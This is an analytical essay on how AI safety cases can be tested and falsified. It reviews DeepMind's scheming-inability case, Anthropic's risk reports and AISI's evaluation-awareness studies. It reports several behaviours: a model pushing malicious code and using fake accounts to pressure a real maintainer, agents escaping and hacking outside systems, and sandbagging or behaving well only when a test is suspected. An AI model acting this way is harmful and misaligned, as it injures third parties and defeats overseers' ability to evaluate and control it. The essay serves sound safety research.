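Each kind of defeater needs a different answer. A second drill with an accurate clock would deal with the undermining defeater but not the undercutting one. The undercutting defeater is the critic's main objection, and it would remain even if the developer passed such a drill every month.

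### Removing doubts one at a time

In eliminative argumentation, the writer of a safety case lists the reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate them. Confidence in the claim grows as these doubts are eliminated, rather than as favourable results accumulate. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at the Software Engineering Institute.

The developer might list four reasons why a shutdown could take longer than a day: staff might not know the procedure, they might lack the passwords, executives might refuse, and customers might be running copies elsewhere. The drill removes the first two, so the developer's confidence is "two out of four", which counts the doubts removed and doesn't mean the claim has a 50% probability of being true.

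The method's main attraction is that a developer can't raise its score by repeating a test it already knows it will pass. Fifty more drills of the same kind would leave the count of resolved doubts at two out of four. But the count gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, and a developer can lower its score by being honest. If it adds six more doubts to the list, its score falls to two out of ten, whereas a lazy developer that listed only the two resolved doubts would have a perfect score. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to help write the list.

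### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method combines the search for doubts with a stricter form of ordinary argument. It has three parts.

The positive view is the argument that the system is safe. Every step must follow logically from the ones below it, which exposes hidden assumptions. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The argument divides this time between detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the AI down. But the three periods add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer must state this as a separate claim, and a reviewer can then ask whether it holds over a holiday weekend.

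In the negative view, the developer and its critics look for defeaters. The developer has to refute each one, or change the system or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies. Without this stage, an argument could have pathological coherence, where everything fits together because it leaves something out.

A doubt that survives is residual if it is minor and the developer has assessed and accepted the risk. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

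### How confidence shrinks

Barrett and colleagues worked out how quickly small doubts add up in a safety case fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they would have needed to be 99.3% confident in each component.

If a safety case has seven independent components, each 99.3% likely to hold, the probability that all of them hold is 0.993⁷, or about 0.95. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of about 5%. This sum never understates the total doubt, even when the components depend on one another. The table extends the multiplication to larger cases.

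| Claims that must all be true | Overall confidence if each is 99% likely | Needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.83% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.95% |

Hardly anyone can tell a 99.3% chance from a 98% one, particularly when judging whether executives would obey an emergency procedure. Yet seven components at 98% give an overall confidence of only 87%. Practitioners seem to be aware of the problem. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative opinion of putting numbers on confidence, and one had a positive opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the final figure and recommend using it to compare arguments or find weak spots. That seems sensible, since a claim everyone puts at about 70% deserves attention before one they put at about 99%, even if both numbers are rough.

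Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But if half of the doubt about each comes from a mistake they might share, the chance that both fail is about 11%, so the chance that at least one is sound is only about 89%.

### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

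In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Simplified, the argument was:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, along with the ability to act on that knowledge.
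2. This model lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness.
3. So it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of possible attacks. It supported the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

An outside team reviewed this case in April 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes six people working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that nobody's doubts would influence the others. They then divided the work and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Leveson recommends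 this attitude to counter confirmation bias in the people who write a safety case.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the "or" in the second premise makes the conclusion harder to refute. Even if a model did very well on every stealth test, the conclusion would stand as long as the model failed the awareness tests. The reviewers argued that either ability might be enough to do harm, because users may give a model information it couldn't have worked out itself, and a model with no stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their checks. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities.

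The two halves of the premise also share a weakness, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail both sets. The second half therefore adds less confidence than an independent argument would. DeepMind listed sandbagging among its own defeaters.

### What counted as severe harm

DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore drew on a New York law and British security guidance to define it themselves, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

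The term "internal deployment" was similarly unclear. It could have meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. If a model had caused an outage at Google Cloud, DeepMind could have said that the harm was not severe or that this was not the kind of deployment it had meant. Nothing suggests that DeepMind left the terms open for that purpose, but their vagueness would have allowed either response.

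### Two counterexamples, and a better one

DeepMind supported its first premise partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers therefore looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight.

Two clear cases show that faulty software can cause a disaster without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

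Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it isn't a counterexample by their definition. CrowdStrike's loss is one, though DeepMind could reply that it had sabotage in mind and that the CrowdStrike failure was an accident. That would only partly answer the objection, because checks that let through a disastrous update written by mistake would probably have let through the same update written on purpose.

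The French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, looks like a better example. In 2008 it lost €4.9 billion after the trader Jérôme Kerviel concealed unauthorised bets. The concealment was deliberate, and the loss was far above the threshold. DeepMind could answer that Kerviel must have had top human-level stealth. But it never defined that term precisely, so it could say the same of anyone who got past the checks, and no human example could refute the premise.

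### What the tests supported

Two of the reviewers judged how far each test result favoured DeepMind's claim, an approach similar to using a likelihood ratio. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than publishing numbers, because their estimates would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

| DeepMind's claim | On the tests it ran | In real deployment |
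|---|---|---|
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The safety case needs the right-hand column because a deployed model comes with memory, tools, permissions and monitors. The reviewers' diagram of such a system has eleven components, and DeepMind had tested only one, the model.

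The eleven awareness tests were also less varied than the number suggests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A formula from Assurance 2.0 shows why this matters. If C is the claim, E₁ the evidence so far and E₂ a new piece of evidence, then:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

New evidence therefore supports a claim most when it would be unlikely overall but likely if the claim is true. Suppose the model has failed eight of the configuration tasks, and a reader is 50% confident that it lacks awareness. The reader puts the chance that it fails the ninth at 97% overall, and at 99% if it lacks awareness. A ninth failure would then raise the reader's confidence only to 51%. If the next task were quite different, the reader might put the chance of failure at 60% overall, and at 95% if the model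 lacks awareness. Failure would then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 79%.

The results of the five stealth tests were also mixed. The reviewers thought two of them gave real support for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to hide evidence of what it had done, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. In a third test, models influenced people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time, which if anything counts against the claim.

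### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, because a list of defeaters can look like a set of minor objections. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

The first challenge was that DeepMind's tests lacked safeguards against sandbagging and that its awareness tests were narrow. The second was that DeepMind relied on human oversight even though AI systems can work faster than people can check, reviewers get tired of alerts, and DeepMind had not said who would review what or who could switch the model off. The third was that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls updates and whether anyone can veto a release.

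The second counter-case seems the most useful, because DeepMind could answer it by describing its oversight and showing how well it works. Parts of the other two would apply to almost any AI developer. For instance, the reviewers note that safety-critical industries may require failure rates of about one in a billion, which nobody can establish by testing a system from the outside. They may well be right, but an objection that applies equally to every AI safety case doesn't help distinguish good cases from bad ones.

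### What would have ended the case

DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers pointed out that during this time DeepMind would be trying to build some of the abilities the argument assumes the model lacks. Planning and an understanding of other minds make a model both more useful and better at deception. The reviewers asked for a part of the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

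The safety case implied that a model doing well on both sets of tests would refute its second premise. This made the case more falsifiable than many safety arguments. But DeepMind described its pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that its human comparison scores should be treated with caution. After an unwelcome result, it would have had plausible reasons to adjust the pass marks or the scores.

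All this criticism assumes that someone relied on the argument to release a model, which isn't certain. The model's published documentation cites the case, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had supported a decision or was research. It looks much better as a research paper. The reviewers praised it for setting out its argument and some of its weaknesses more clearly than most developers do, and that clarity is largely why they could criticise it in such detail.

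### AI as critic

Four person-months is a long time for a developer that releases several models a year, so researchers have begun to use language models as critics. In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues proposed a process called CoDefeater and reported that, on two systems, the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. This result shows that models can suggest doubts, but gives little indication of how many serious ones they miss.

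In 2025, Barrett and colleagues used models to rate how likely a defeater was to hold. They assigned 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies gave their estimates, received a summary of one another's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The average estimate was between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters to a case about cyberattacks, and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme.

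Fifty copies of one model will tend to share its mistakes, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, even though Barrett and colleagues were encouraged that repeated runs gave similar results. The estimates for the first seven doubts also barely differ, which limits their use in deciding which doubt to tackle first.

Anthropic went further and had one of its models review its own risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August report misrepresented, left out or concealed too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by declaring its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, and called the draft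 candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data.
- Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

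Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report anyway.

Readers have more reason to believe Claude's criticisms of the draft than its praise. A model inclined to protect Anthropic, or itself, would also have called the draft candid, so that verdict is very weak evidence. The criticisms went against the company's interest, and the company accepted them. Even so, a few mild criticisms can make praise look earned, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell what else Claude might have found. Anthropic could measure how well Claude detects omissions by removing several known incidents from a draft and counting how many it notices are missing.

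### When to stop looking for doubts

Anthropic's August report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objects that dealing with those eight threats provides little evidence about threats that aren't on the list. Anthropic chose the eight and prepared for them, so they aren't a fair sample of what might go wrong.

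The same report contains a good example. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic published its February report during that period. According to The Next Web, the company now admits it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It could have resolved every doubt on its February list without discovering this problem. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and says that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

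Reviewers can't be sure they have found every defeater, or reason to doubt a safety case, but they can estimate roughly how many they have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another, working separately, finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The first reviewer has found 40% of the second's list. If the first reviewer also found about 40% of all the defeaters, there are about 30 in total, of which the two reviewers have found 18. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss the defeaters that are hardest to spot.

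It's also unclear how much the formal methods add to careful reading. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found that many of their eventual concerns were in the notes from their first, unstructured reading, especially the notes of the more experienced members. The two who graded the evidence said that grading made them examine it from different angles, but that the results were not directly useful. The team still concluded that Assurance 2.0 had served them well. However, the team included Bloomfield, who helped create the method, and no second team worked without it for comparison.

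### Who decides which doubts are credible?

Assurance 2.0 aims for a point where no credible doubt remains. A developer who claims to have reached that point can dismiss any new doubt as not credible, which makes the claim as hard to refute as "the model is safe when people use it properly". The developer could make the claim testable by predicting that an outside team with full access and four months to work won't find a defeater that changes the decision. The developer would also have to agree beforehand on who judges whether the team has found one.

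Critics need a similar discipline, because someone who sets out to break a safety case will always find some objection. The review of DeepMind's case lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified, but nobody knows how many the same team would have found in an excellent case. The reviewers suggested remedies for 12 of the 20, such as narrowing the main claim or testing the whole deployed system. This helps because DeepMind could act on these suggestions and check whether the objections still stand. They thought the remedies for the other eight were obvious or covered by the first 12. One of those eight is the doubt about sandbagging, for which the remedy is far from obvious. The reviewers fault DeepMind for not looking inside the model or trying to draw out hidden abilities, but they don't say what result would have satisfied them.

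## Arguments about misalignment that tests cannot detect

A misaligned model might behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes misalignment hard to detect, because a careful misaligned model and an aligned one would both pass. The leading models now suspect tests very often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

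### Two arguments that mirror each other

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as coding assistants for an AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed none. People draw opposite lessons from results like this. The reassuring argument runs:

1. Testers gave the model many chances to misbehave.
2. It behaved well.
3. A misaligned model would have misbehaved at least once.
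4. So the model is aligned.

The suspicious argument runs:

1. A model with hidden aims could recognise a test, and would expect its developers to retrain it if it misbehaved.
2. So it would behave well in tests.
3. An aligned model would also behave well in tests.
4. So good behaviour shows nothing.

Step 3 of the reassuring argument and step 2 of the suspicious one are both guesses about how often a misaligned model would pass. The reassuring argument holds only if that rate is near zero, and the suspicious one holds only if it is almost as high as the rate for aligned models. Neither argument gives evidence for its guess.

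The suspicious guess also assumes that the model has aims beyond the task in front of it, can tell tests from real use, and can keep up the act without slipping. Researchers can study each of these assumptions separately. Even if they all hold, the argument only shows that passing a test should leave our suspicion unchanged. Someone who becomes more suspicious because the model behaved so well is reasoning like the witches' accusers Spee described.

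The hypothesis that a model is misaligned despite passing its tests need not be as empty as Flew's invisible gardener. A model that always behaved well would harm nobody, so the hypothesis matters only because it predicts bad behaviour somewhere outside the tests. That makes it falsifiable, although the decisive observation might come too late to be useful. Anyone who holds it should be able to say where they expect the bad behaviour to appear.

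### What a pass is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If q is the chance that a misaligned model passes, then:

P(misaligned | pass) = 0.10 × q / (0.10 × q + 0.90 × 0.95)

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
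| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 94% | 9.9% | 12% |

In the top row, the test is useful whether the model passes or fails. In the bottom row, either result is almost useless, because aligned models fail nearly as often as misaligned ones.

A critic can still consistently treat passes as weak evidence of alignment and failures as strong evidence of misalignment, provided that an aligned model would hardly ever fail. Suppose aligned models pass 99.9% of the time and misaligned ones 94%. If the probability of misalignment starts at 10%, a pass lowers it to 9.5% and a failure raises it to 87%. Expected changes in belief must cancel out, and they do here because failures would be very rare.

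As with the rare failures in the earlier example, repeating the test soon stops helping. Suppose the 10% probability of misalignment consists of 8% for careless misalignment, which would pass 5% of the time, and 2% for careful misalignment, which would pass as often as an aligned model. One pass cuts the total probability from 10% to 2.6%, but no number of passes can bring it below about 2.2%. The reassuring argument is therefore right that passing is evidence against careless misalignment, but passing is no evidence against the careful kind, as the suspicious argument holds.

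Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, has estimated how far evidence could reduce this kind of doubt. He considered an AI that outperforms the best human experts and that companies build within about four years. In the most favourable case, all the observable evidence, from the AI's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, would point away from scheming. He thought there was roughly a 15% chance of this outcome, and that even then he might put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To bring the existential risk down to 0.25%, he would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. Some of that reduction could come from control, meaning measures that would limit the harm even if the AI were scheming, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that companies couldn't get a tenfold improvement from control without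 too great a burden.

Greenblatt expects such estimates to depend heavily on people's initial odds, and they do. Someone whose initial odds of scheming were a tenth of his would reach about 0.3% on the same evidence, which is close to the target even without control measures. His position is falsifiable, since he says what kinds of evidence would change his estimate and by roughly how much. But two people with different initial odds could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to build the system.

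### The dispute over "stories of doom"

The best-known accusation of unfalsifiability in this debate comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that training methods like today's will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The main objections to it are roughly these:

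1. A theory about what training does to AIs should make testable predictions about the AIs that already exist. If it only makes predictions about superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".
2. The book's online appendix offers six lines of evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. These are human vices, so they fit human-like drives better than alien ones.
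3. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that the training data didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to sound friendly.
5. One could discount anyone's behaviour in this way. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office.

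The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies. In an office that sacked everyone who didn't bring them, bringing cookies would be very weak evidence of generosity. The third objection is better. When a model behaves well with a new tool or in an unfamiliar situation, its training in friendly conversation explains the behaviour less fully, so the behaviour is stronger evidence of alignment.

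The first two objections are also in some tension. If blackmail and flattery are evidence against alien drives, then the theory of alien drives has implications for current models, and the evidence counts against it rather than showing that it can't be tested. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger objection about conduct. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with this all along. That would be an ad hoc rescue, if it is a fair account of what the two said earlier.

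When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that the relevant behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so the case has to rest partly on logic. The same commenter complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss it as a toy. This complaint is fair because a sceptic who rejects demonstrations for being artificial, and also cites the lack of natural ones, leaves no room for evidence either. Another commenter thought the argument about alien drives was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

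Someone can also accept nearly everything Barnett and colleagues say about current models and remain worried. Two days after their essay, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. His view doesn't require today's models to be hiding anything. It accepts their good behaviour as evidence that they are aligned, and the remaining disagreement is about how well that behaviour predicts what future models will do.

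*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien, 2026) points to AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents make it harder to say that AIs reliably stay within bounds. They are weaker evidence for alien drives, because a model overeager to finish its task might do the same things. Barnett and colleagues had named that sort of cheating as one of the more plausible risks, but their essay doesn't say how many such incidents, or how serious, would change their minds about the book.

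### Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a detailed version of the reassuring argument. Its Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in Mythos 5 and in an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. "Pervasive" means that the misalignment would show across a wide range of inputs, and "unknown" that nobody has seen signs of it. Anthropic supports the claim with four others:

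| Claim | Anthropic's verdict on such misalignment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Unlikely | Earlier models had similar training and showed no sign of it. |
| 3.2 | Somewhat unlikely | When researchers deliberately trained models to be this misaligned, the result was not subtle. |
| 3.3 | Somewhat unlikely | Training should rarely produce a model whose bad behaviour appears only after release. |
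| 3.4 | Unlikely | The alignment assessment found none, and Anthropic thinks the assessment holds up against evaluation awareness. |

The overall verdict, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four verdicts beneath it. That is justified if the four are reasonably independent, but they partly rest on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on). If a model had such capabilities, a clean track record and a clean assessment would both be much less reassuring.

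Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of misalignment again starts at 10%, and that the track record and the assessment each have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the model being aligned. If the two were independent, together they would lower the probability to 0.4%. If there is instead a 20% chance that a misaligned model would be covert enough to look clean on both, the probability falls only to 2.5%, about six times the figure under independence. Claim 1 therefore deserves more of a reviewer's time than any of the four.

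Another difficulty comes from the word "unknown". Once someone discovers a new kind of misbehaviour, it is known, and so falls under Anthropic's Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Each discovery could therefore not count against Claim 3. To prevent this, a reader can treat Claim 3 as a statement about the models as they stood on 15 July, the date up to which the report applies. If someone later finds severe and pervasive misalignment in Mythos 5, then Claim 3 was false in July, even though the misalignment is now known.

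Anthropic does take some unfavorable evidence into account. It became less confident in Claim 3.2 after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it lists ways its whole argument could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. Its overall risk rating has also risen in stages, from "very low" in February to "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an assessment of an earlier Mythos model, and then to "low" in August.

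### METR agrees, for a different reason

METR reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw some examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence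 suggests.

Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was "low" but disagreed widely about the grounds for saying so. In Mayo's terms, METR doubted that Anthropic had tested its conclusion severely, since the report might have looked much the same if the risk had been higher. METR's own reason for calling the risk low gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas alignment, if Anthropic had established it, might carry over to a successor with similar training.

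METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) relied on a different kind of evidence. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for some weeks without a major incident.

### Better training, or better at spotting tests?

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 cybersecurity exercises with access to the real internet. In the worst case, the model treated a stranger's software project as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer never did. Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

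AISI then built 100 similar simulated exercises to see how other models would behave. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examines the reasons models gave in their chains of thought when they held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
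|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so its score is little evidence of how it would behave if the attack were easy. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it and the other recent Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When AISI's researchers read Opus 5.5's reasoning by hand, they found that suspecting a test generally led the model not to attack.

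Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour, whereas AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to alignment. Both could be right, since "may have contributed" is a weak claim that hardly any result would contradict. Anthropic could strengthen the claim by estimating how much of the fall from 60% came from alignment training.

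Training may also have taught the models to do well on this type of test and not much else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Such a model might not recognise the test, yet still misbehave in a situation that looks different enough from it.

### When the excuse works in both directions

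Evaluation awareness lets critics dismiss good test results and developers dismiss bad ones. If a model attacks someone in a simulation, its developer can say that it knew nobody was real. That may well be true of some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, since in 89% of its runs its output included the claim that the results it was getting were fabricated. But simulated tests can't change anyone's mind if critics discount every pass and developers discount every failure.

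Järviniemi and colleagues tested the developers' excuse on Mythos 5, which had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. If the model attacked only because it believed this, it should have stopped once it learned otherwise. The researchers reran the task in a simulation and added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When it went on with the task, it continued the attack in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

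Mythos 5's own reasoning was unfalsifiable. Its most common argument, which appeared in 90% of its answers about the maintainer, was that the maintainer must be a planted AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. Real programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is about 1. The model also argued that a proper exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Occasionally it treated consistent dates across several websites as a sign of a very good simulation, though one would expect consistent dates on the real internet. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on.

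They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model is dangerous if it mistakes real people for simulated ones, and models do sometimes say they are in a simulation outside tests. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Under this advice, a simulated attack can still count for less than a real one, but a developer can't dismiss it without further evidence.

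### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The most direct way to estimate how often a misaligned model would pass is to build misaligned models and test them. Researchers train models to have hidden aims, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask testers who don't know which is which to find them. If the testers miss 6 out of 20, the pass rate for misaligned models is about 30%, the figure in the top row of the earlier table. But with only 20 models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so a pass would lower the 10% suspicion of misalignment to between about 1% and 6%.

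The weakness of testing with planted misalignment is that it may not resemble the natural kind. Anthropic says that its own deliberately misaligned models weren't subtle, so catching them is reassuring only if a naturally misaligned model would be as easy to detect. Greenblatt also doubts that researchers can easily build good imitations of real scheming. Detection rates from planted models are probably best read as an upper limit on how often the same testers would detect natural misalignment.

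Researchers can also check how a model behaves when it is less likely to recognise the test. If the newer Claude models behave well because of better training, they should behave about as well when they don't suspect a test. If recognition explains the improvement, their attack rate should rise towards that of Mythos 5. Suppose a newer model voices no suspicion in 100 of 300 runs. Researchers would expect about 60 attacks in those 100 runs if recognition explains the improvement, and almost none if training does.

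This comparison is harder when a model usually suspects a test. A model that suspects one 96% of the time provides only about four unsuspecting runs in 100. Four clean runs would be surprising if its true attack rate were 60% (a chance of under 3%), but not if the rate were 10% (a chance of 66%). A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while working, yet when AISI asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. The question may have prompted some of those answers by inviting the model to think about purposes. More realistic simulations would help with both problems, and Järviniemi and colleagues are working on them.

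The remaining source of evidence is real use, and what it reveals depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. That search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

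The wider scan found all four incidents again, which is modest evidence that it works. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four only about 6% of the time. But the four came from the same evaluation partner and probably looked alike. The first stage also searched for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic could learn more by hiding invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

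Incidents in real use should fall roughly in line with the test scores if better training explains the newer models' results, and much less if the explanation is the models recognizing the tests. AISI has stopped giving models open internet access in these tests. That was plainly the right decision for the people the models could have affected online, but it means that nobody will see how the newer models would have behaved in the conditions that Mythos 5 faced.

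A long clean record wouldn't refute the claim that a misaligned model will wait until it can succeed. Anyone who makes this claim needs to say what success would require, such as a particular level of ability or kind of access, and what they would conclude if a model met those requirements for a year and still behaved well. Otherwise they can push back the predicted date after each clean year.

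## Whether auditors can demand conditions for revision

Some developers already name results that would change their conclusions, and most of the others could. It is less clear whether an auditor can insist on it. An auditor here means anyone outside the company who checks its safety argument, whether a nonprofit like METR, a hired specialist or a regulator's own staff. The case for insisting has four premises:

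1. Without a revision condition, an auditor has nothing to check.
2. Developers can name such conditions.
3. Outsiders can see whether the conditions have come about.
4. When one does, someone can make the developer act.

If all four are true, an auditor should reject any safety argument that comes without a revision condition.

### What an auditor can check without one

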